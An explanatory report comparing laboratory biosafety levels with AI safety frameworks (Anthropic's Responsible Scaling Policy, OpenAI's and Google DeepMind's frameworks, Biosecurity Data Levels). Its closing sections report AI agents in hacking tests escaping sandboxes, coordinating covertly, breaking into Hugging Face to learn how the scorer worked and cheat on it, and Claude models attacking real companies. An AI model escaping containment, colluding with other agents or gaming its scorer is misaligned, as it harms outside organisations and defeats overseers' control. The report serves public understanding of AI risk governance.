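The second is the biosafety level (BSL), which describes a way of working. It is a package of practices, safety equipment and building features, and a laboratory assigns it to a project or activity, as ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements* explains. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department.)

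Risk group and biosafety level numbers often match. As a general rule, the University of Montana's *Biosafety Principles* recommends the level that corresponds to the highest risk group in the room. Someone working with *E. coli* (Risk Group 1), Epstein-Barr virus (Risk Group 2) and the tuberculosis bacterium (Risk Group 3) at the same time should therefore use BSL-3. But the rule has exceptions, and the World Health Organization came to think the similar numbering did harm. A draft of the fourth edition of WHO's laboratory manual called it a misconception that the risk group directly determines the level, because risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The published edition replaced the four numbered levels with core, heightened and maximum measures.

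Countries can put the same germ in different risk groups. In November 2025 the biosafety committee at the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, discussed a project on two species of the fungus *Cryptococcus*. According to the center's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026), the American manual puts both species in Risk Group 2, while Canada puts one of them, *C. gattii*, in Risk Group 3. Canada still permits BSL-2 for *C. gattii* where the risk of aerosols (tiny airborne droplets or particles) is low, so the precautions can be the same in both countries.

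### What each level adds

Primary barriers separate the germ from the worker. The most important is the biosafety cabinet, a box with a fan that draws air in through an opening at the front. This keeps aerosols from drifting out toward the worker, and a fine filter catches them before the air leaves the cabinet. Gloves, goggles and respirators are also primary barriers. Secondary barriers are features of the room and building, such as doors, sinks and ventilation, that protect people outside the laboratory. Each biosafety level keeps the controls of the level below it.

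BSL-1 suits agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. People work at an open bench in coats, gloves and eye protection. The room needs a door and a sink but does not need a biosafety cabinet.

BSL-2 is for moderately dangerous agents, such as *Salmonella*. These agents mostly infect people through needle pricks, splashes and contaminated hands. The laboratory limits who may enter during work, and staff take special care with sharp objects and use a cabinet for any procedure that might splash or create an aerosol. The laboratory also has self-closing doors, an eyewash, and an autoclave (a chamber that sterilizes with pressurized steam) or another means of decontamination.

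Most of the precautions added at BSL-3 concern the air, because the agents handled at this level can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Staff handle all live material in a cabinet and may need respirators. They enter through two self-closing doors in a row. The ventilation draws air from the corridor into the laboratory and doesn't recirculate the exhaust. If someone drops a tube outside the cabinet, this airflow helps keep the aerosol out of the corridor, but it gives much less protection to the person who dropped the tube.

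BSL-4 is for agents such as Marburg virus that spread through the air in a laboratory, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle agents inside fully enclosed cabinets through built-in gloves. In a suit laboratory, they wear full-body suits with their own air supply, kept at a higher pressure than the room so that air flows out through any tear. Staff change clothes on the way in, and those in suits shower on the way out. The laboratory has an airlock, a sealed inner shell and its own air system, and occupies a separate building or an isolated zone. Staff inspect the containment and life-support systems every day.

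### One bacterium at two levels

The sixth edition introduced a six-step cycle for choosing precautions. The cycle follows the sequence "plan, do, check, act", according to *BMBL 6 Summary of Changes* (2022) from ABSA, the American biosafety association. Suppose, for example, that a hospital laboratory wants to look for the tuberculosis bacterium in patients' sputum under a microscope, and also to grow it in culture to find out which drugs kill it.

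1. Identify the hazards of the agent. Tuberculosis is in Risk Group 3, spreads through the air and may take fewer than ten bacteria to infect someone, though antibiotics usually cure it. Emory University's *Mycobacterium Tuberculosis* reports that laboratory workers who handle it get tuberculosis three times as often as those who don't. All this is the same for both tasks.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure. A technician can prepare a microscope slide without creating much aerosol. Growing a culture multiplies the bacteria, and shaking, pipetting or spilling it can put many of them into the air.
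3. Choose the level and any extra precautions. George Washington University's *Tuberculosis (TB)* gives BSL-2 for work on patients' samples that produces no aerosols, and BSL-3 for growing and handling cultures. It also recommends fixing slides on a warming tray instead of in a flame. If work on a patient's sample would produce an aerosol, Emory University keeps it at BSL-2 but moves it into a cabinet.
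4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check the skills of the staff and the condition of the equipment. A technician who is good with a microscope may never have worked in a respirator.
6. Review the arrangement regularly and whenever something changes. A laboratory that has only made slides needs a new assessment before it grows its first culture.

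The second step makes the difference here, and a rough calculation shows why:

dose inhaled = bacteria per milliliter × milliliters inhaled

Suppose the sputum holds 10,000 bacteria per milliliter and the culture 100 million, and that an accident makes the technician inhale a millionth of a milliliter. From the sputum she would inhale 0.01 bacteria on average, or about a 1% chance of inhaling even one. From the culture she would inhale about 100. (These are round numbers, and some patients' sputum holds far more, which is a good reason to use the cabinet.)

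The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex (MTBC)* gives the same reasoning. Many biosafety level 3 requirements exist to stop airborne spread, so diagnostic work that creates few aerosols can sometimes go ahead without those requirements.

### Who decides and who enforces

According to ASPR, the scientist in charge of a project, the institution's biosafety staff and its biosafety committee jointly decide on the biosafety level. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the committee assesses the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people involved as well as the germ, and reviews the plans for security and emergencies.

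Such committees exist largely because NIH requires them. Any institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow NIH's guidelines for all such work, whoever pays for it. It must also have a committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. An institution that doesn't comply risks losing its funding. A private company that takes no such money may have no federal duty to set up a committee.

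CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) has no inspectors ("There are no BMBL police", according to a Michigan State University slide), but it can become binding indirectly. Its fifth edition acknowledged that legislation and regulation had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances. A funder can also make compliance a condition of a grant.

Select agents are germs and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants, such as the anthrax bacterium. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed two laws in 2002 that led to binding regulations for these agents. The health and agriculture departments run the program jointly and must tell Congress each year about thefts, losses and releases, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). A laboratory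 must register before it may hold a listed agent, and everyone with access must pass a background check. Violations can lead to fines or prison.

A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires laboratories to secure select agents according to the risk of "misuse, theft, loss, and accidental release", while limiting the burden on legitimate research. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people held an active clearance in 2024, and the government denied access to 18. CDC and the agriculture department's inspection service made 196 inspections, 53 of them together. In 2025 the program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

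Tuberculosis is not a select agent, so the hospital laboratory in the example would answer mainly to its own committee, its funders and whoever licenses it to test patients' samples.

### How often do germs infect workers or escape?

American laboratories reported 639 releases of select agents to CDC from 2004 to 2010. Under the select agent rules, a "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory, so most such reports do not describe a germ getting out of the building. Eleven of the 639 reports involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. About 10,600 people had approved access in 2010. If that number held throughout, the risk was about one infection a year for every 6,800 people (10,639 × 7 ÷ 11). In 2024 laboratories filed 273 release reports, three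 times the earlier yearly average, though the increase may reflect more careful reporting. None of the 2024 releases led to illness or spread.

The same program received nine reports of lost material in 2024 and no reports of theft. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were errors in the records.

Canada's figures cover many more germs because the country requires reporting for human pathogens and toxins generally. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reported 40 exposure incidents in 2022, or 3.8 for every 100 active licenses, with two suspected infections.

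*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) covers the nine exposures in that period that made someone ill, about 3% of the roughly 320 confirmed exposures. *Salmonella* and *E. coli* caused six of the nine. Laboratories usually handle the disease-causing strains of both at BSL-2, so the most dangerous germs did not cause the most illnesses. Most of those infected were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, which suggests that training alone is not enough.

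*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal. Procedural errors by staff contributed to 69.3% of the incidents, and a better building would not have prevented many of those. Three quarters of the escapes involved Risk Group 3 pathogens. The virus that causes SARS escaped six times after the 2003 epidemic: once from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, once from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four times from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China.

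Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks outside the facility. Two of their best-known cases did not happen in ordinary research laboratories. The 1955 polio vaccine incident in the United States was a manufacturing failure, and the 1979 anthrax release in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from a military plant.

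All these numbers are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no list is complete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on people reporting their own accidents. Workers may also not know that they have anything to report. Stony Brook University says that aerosols are the suspected cause of up to 80% of reported laboratory infections, and inhaling an aerosol is easier to miss than a needle prick. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* adds that laboratories often fail to identify which of their procedures produce aerosols, although the second step of the risk assessment calls for this.

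It's also hard to know how many infections the levels prevent, because nobody would grow tuberculosis without them for comparison. The American figures do suggest that infections are rare where trained staff work under binding rules and regular inspection, but they are little evidence about laboratories without that oversight.

### Laboratories where AI directs the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that both the choice of experiments and the physical work be automated. This excludes a robot that follows a fixed script while a person picks the experiments, and a program whose suggestions a person carries out by hand. One of the paper's examples is ARES, a system that grew carbon nanotubes, analyzed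 them and adjusted the growth conditions itself.

In a wet laboratory run by an AI model, the model's mistakes can release chemicals or germs. *Safe-SDL* (2026), by researchers at several Chinese institutions, points out that existing safety rules assume a person is present who will notice a reaction overheating. A language model can write instructions that a machine accepts as valid but that would produce a toxic gas or drive a robot arm into a bottle. The paper also warns about faulty sensors that mislead the model and attackers who manipulate it into a dangerous procedure. The researchers tested current models on a set of laboratory safety questions and found significant failures. Newer models may do better, but the researchers want a design that stays safe even when the model is wrong.

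Their first safeguard is a set of fixed limits on what the laboratory may do. These can cover temperature, pressure, which chemicals may meet, where a robot arm may move, and the order of steps. Each limit is a function c of the laboratory's state x, and the system may operate only where every one of them satisfies:

c(x) ≤ 0

For a reactor that must stay at or below 80°C, c is the temperature minus 80.

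A limit of this kind can trigger too late, because a reactor heating quickly at 79°C will overshoot. The second safeguard, a control barrier function, therefore restricts how fast the system may approach the limit. Let h be the remaining margin, here 80 minus the temperature. The controller allows only actions that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ sets how fast the reactor may warm as it approaches its 80°C limit. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 2°C a minute at 60°C, by 0.5°C at 75°C, and not at all at 80°C. If the model's command is to warm by 3°C a minute at 60°C, the controller reduces the rate to 2°C. The controller changes commands only as much as safety requires. The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, a correct description of the reaction, and enough cooling power. In a thermal runaway, as in the battery fires, the cooling power would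 not be enough.

The third safeguard supplies the stop conditions. The system treats each operation as a transaction, like a bank transfer that goes through either completely or not at all. It records the request, reserves the equipment and notes its current state, simulates the operation, and checks the result against the limits. The machines act only after these steps, under continuous monitoring, and the system then confirms that the laboratory is in the expected state. If any stage fails, the system aborts the operation, starts a return to the earlier state, and creates a log for investigators.

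Returning to the earlier state may not be possible because, as Xu and colleagues note, physical actions are often irreversible. Nobody can unmix two chemicals, for example. Instead, the system may have to close the valves, cool the reactor and wait for a person. The final check can also fail, because what the software commanded, what the machine did and what the sensor recorded can all differ. A pump set to deliver 5 milliliters might deliver 4 while its meter shows 5, so the check needs a separate instrument.

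These methods work better for temperature and pressure than for germs, because no ordinary sensor immediately detects a live bacterium leaving a cabinet. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must halt for review. It also calls for a central registry of accidents and near misses, and for proof of biosafety standards before anyone gets access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. Part of GovAI's concern is that AI will bring in hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that have no biosafety staff. For biological work, a stop condition would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a loss of inward airflow, a broken tube, or a plan that names an unapproved organism.

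The biosafety levels still apply when a robot does the work. A tuberculosis culture is just as dangerous when a robot handles it, and someone has to go in to repair the robot. The six-step assessment is harder to apply, because staff should repeat it whenever a procedure changes. A person might change a procedure every few months, but an AI system could do it several times a day, far too often for a committee to review each version. The committee could instead approve a range of organisms, volumes and procedures in advance and require the system to stop before going outside that range. One existing threshold is 10 liters, above which NIH's guidelines require special oversight, according to Missouri S&T's *Principles & Concepts*. Software could easily enforce it.

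## Which AI schemes were modeled on biosafety levels?

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels for AI models are explicitly modeled on the biosafety levels. So are the Biosecurity Data Levels, which a group of researchers proposed for the biological data that some models learn from. A proposal on an internet forum adapts the BMBL, the American biosafety manual, to AI principle by principle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attach stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, but they do not use the biosafety numbering.

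| Scheme | What it grades | What raises the level | What the level requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum proposal | Models | Possible harm; ability to self-copy | Tighter containment, without a list of controls | Left open |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Models, later sets of safeguards | Dangerous capabilities | Set controls, or a pause | Anthropic |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Models and the pace of AI progress | Any of four thresholds | Company plans and published risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
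| OpenAI (2025 version) | Models, field by field | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release, or already during development | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Models, field by field | Critical Capability Levels | A security level and a written safety case | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Datasets | What a model could learn about dangerous viruses | Controlled access | Any government or funder that adopts them |

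### A biosafety manual for AI

According to the forum proposal, a biology laboratory has an obvious reason to protect its staff, because scientists can catch the diseases they study, while an AI model poses less immediate danger to the people who work with it. The author, who disclaims expertise in biosafety, therefore thinks AI guidelines may have to be binding, unlike the BMBL. An office in the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, could recruit experts to write them and ask businesses and the public for comments.

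Several of the manual's principles carry over easily. Containment would mean keeping a dangerous model off the market. Risk assessment would cover leaks, including unintentional ones, such as when an employee sends a sensitive file through an unencrypted messaging service. Summaries of individual models, with advice on safe uses, would replace the manual's summaries of individual germs. Developers would repeat the six-step assessment as their models changed.

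Precaution is harder to apply to AI labs. When biologists know too little about a germ, they can add better suits or more ventilation, but the author is unsure what an AI lab could add without obstructing research.

Grading is also harder. Biologists consider an agent's infectivity, transmissibility and origin, the severity of the disease it causes, and the work they plan to do with it. The proposal suggests that infectivity might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself, transmissibility to how fast it does so, and severity to the harm it causes. It has no counterpart for origin or planned work. It also doesn't set thresholds between levels, though it mentions that a scoring system like one in Canadian law could do so.

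### Anthropic's original levels

Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels. It set them out in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19, 2023, which also included a formal test of whether a model could copy itself. The policy dealt only with catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

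ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as one that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to a weapon maker. A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways:

- It substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks.
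- It succeeded at least half the time on a set of tasks that tested whether it could replicate and survive on its own.

Testers had to include anything the model could do with added tools or further training that cost less than 1% of the original training.

Each level had containment measures for storing the weights and deployment measures for using the model. At ASL-3, the containment measures were meant to make criminals unlikely to steal the weights and to make theft expensive even for a state. Experts also had to test the model before release, and Anthropic promised not to deploy it if they found a risk of catastrophe.

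Anthropic gave the levels force by promising to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew the containment measures in place, and to delay a release if the deployment measures weren't ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic defined only the lower AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in detail because nobody had yet built the models that the higher levels would cover. Biologists can write rules for BSL-4 because pathogens such as Marburg virus already exist. Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

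### Revisions and the first use of ASL-3

At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards it needed. Anthropic separated the two in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, much as biologists separate risk groups from biosafety levels. It kept "ASL" for the safeguards and called the dangerous abilities "capability thresholds".

The new version also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for ASL-3, and kept it only as a checkpoint for further study. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers or exaggerate old ones.

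On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses under the first policy. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete groups. In version 2.2, on May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats all of its safeguards, than by theft.

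Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed it but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2. ASL-3 mainly added classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model's weights. The exemption for insiders had made the security standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic needed to meet it.

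### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had reached another threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. On February 10 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said such assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) promised to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

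Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July in version 3.4, has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- enough access and autonomy for a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe
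- automated research, or a dramatic acceleration of research, in sensitive fields such as AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The term "ASL" now refers only to safeguards already in use. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now wants the developers of those models to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

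Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research, though it concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. In 2023, it had allowed a model to drop a level if society's defenses improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

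Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Two kinds of public document replaced some of the old commitments. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, and Anthropic grades itself against them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain the dangers of Anthropic's models and why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

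The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments. Fixed levels forced Anthropic either to act or to admit that it hadn't, whereas a company can always persuade itself that its argument is strong. The policy doesn't automatically block any release, or require a delay in the case thezvi considers most likely, a close race with a less careful rival. The planned safeguards for automated research deal mostly with theft and misuse, and thezvi thinks they neglect the central danger, which is AI improving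 itself too quickly for people to control.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release. As thezvi acknowledges, this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete.

Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than the policy requires. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking, but Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic did this voluntarily, so outsiders would have had no rule to hold it to if it had chosen otherwise.

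The roadmap has produced mixed results, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal was to develop an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as the company's paid outside testers, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. Its automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, each pairing a question with a version of the classifiers. But Anthropic retired a goal on checking whether Claude's training and behavior followed the company's published principles, after testing its methods less extensively than planned. It also built a prototype of a high-security research environment without the matching physical security controls, because it prioritized other work.

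### How Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1

Anthropic now classifies models against two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, had reached CB-1 because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

Under the policy, a model meets CB-2 if a well-funded team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. There may be only a few hundred such specialists. Anthropic decided, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, because the model was still much less capable than the company's researchers and engineers.

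Based on these judgments, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. A CB-2 finding would have changed less than a move from BSL-2 to BSL-3 does. If a model reaches the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

### A threshold for the pace of research

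One way to meet the automated research threshold depends on the company's rate of progress rather than the ability of any single model. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

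Doubling the rate means achieving two years of progress in one. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of a model by g each year, the threshold is:

progress in one year = g × g = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so g is 9 and the threshold is 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach that threshold.

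In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. If g is 9, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, just short of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

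Anthropic said in a November 10 filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

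It is unclear what the announcement requires Anthropic to do. The policy's rules on delay and mandatory outside review apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross this threshold, but Anthropic has not named any such model. Its plan at the threshold includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. According to thezvi, the February 2026 roadmap set January 1, 2027 as the target for moving toward such a system.

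Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei (2026) lists such steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed letting regulators block a model's training or release, which would take the final decision away from companies like his own.

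### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could be High in one field and below High in another. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat.

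A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needed them during development, since it could do harm inside the company or after a theft. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leadership, which made the decision under a board committee's oversight.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk in a particular field without added safeguards. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Staff test models for early warning signs to prepare before a model reaches a level. Before releasing a model that has reached one, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk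 is acceptable, for governance bodies to review.

Google DeepMind also recommends a security level for the model's weights for each capability, using RAND's five-step scale. Each step should stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Google DeepMind recommends roughly the second step for weapons and cyberattacks. For AI research, it recommends the third if a model substantially accelerates progress, and the fourth if the model can fully automate a research team's work at a similar cost.

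Competition affects these schemes too. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said that its safeguards would benefit society fully only if other developers adopted similar ones. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the companies that build the models also still do much of the testing themselves.

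### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, which would control access to biological data before anyone trains a model on it. Most biological data would stay open to everyone at level 0. The higher levels would cover data from which a model could learn how a virus's genes affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Controls would increase with the level, from checks on who uses the data to secure computing environments.

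The idea depends on data being hard to replace. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on human viruses. Leaving data out of a model therefore gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it. The levels would work best for new data, because nobody can recall files that are already public.

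### Does any scheme grade the whole facility?

No published scheme appears to grade AI facilities the way biosafety levels grade laboratories, with requirements for physical features such as doors and airflow. The schemes above grade models, data or research progress, and the same model may run in many data centers.

RAND's scale comes closest to the biosafety levels because it includes physical security at the places that hold the weights. But it grades protection against theft, not worker safety, so a site could score well even if its electricians worked on live panels. The Uptime Institute grades whole data centers in four tiers, according to how well their power and cooling withstand maintenance and faults. Its tiers don't reflect how dangerous the models at a site are.

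An AI equivalent of biosafety levels would state which working practices, equipment and building features a site needs for a given activity, such as testing a model's hacking ability. It could leave electrical hazards and theft largely to other rules, as biosafety levels do. No developer or standards body appears to have published such a scheme.

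## Where does the comparison with biosafety hold, and where does it fail?

The argument for running AI labs like biology labs has three premises:

1. Some models are more dangerous than others.
2. People can tell how dangerous a model is before they start work on it.
3. Stricter containment lowers the risk, at a cost worth paying.

If all three are true, a developer should assess each model in advance and keep the dangerous ones at better-contained sites, as biologists do with germs. The idea predates today's models. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) proposed software containers in which researchers could study an intelligent program while guarding against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks from inside.

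In 2026, AI agents in training or under test got onto the internet, and some broke into outside organizations' computers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* counts the best-known case among AI's "lab leaks". These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether the premises hold for AI.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called the flag. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model built only for internal research caused most of the trouble in that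 incident.

The sandboxes relied on a shared internal service for installing software. The service had flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and agents used them to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

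OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the attack's main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. Some agents refused to join, but others joined even after noting that the attack was outside their task.

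METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they said the tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so the public account of the containment failure comes mostly from OpenAI.

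In that account, OpenAI missed several chances to stop. Agents in training had used the same service as a message board since May, and late that month an internal team noticed both this and forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

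Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face already suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated.

OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and it moved their weights to restricted storage. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

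### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, and said that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

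All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
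- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.
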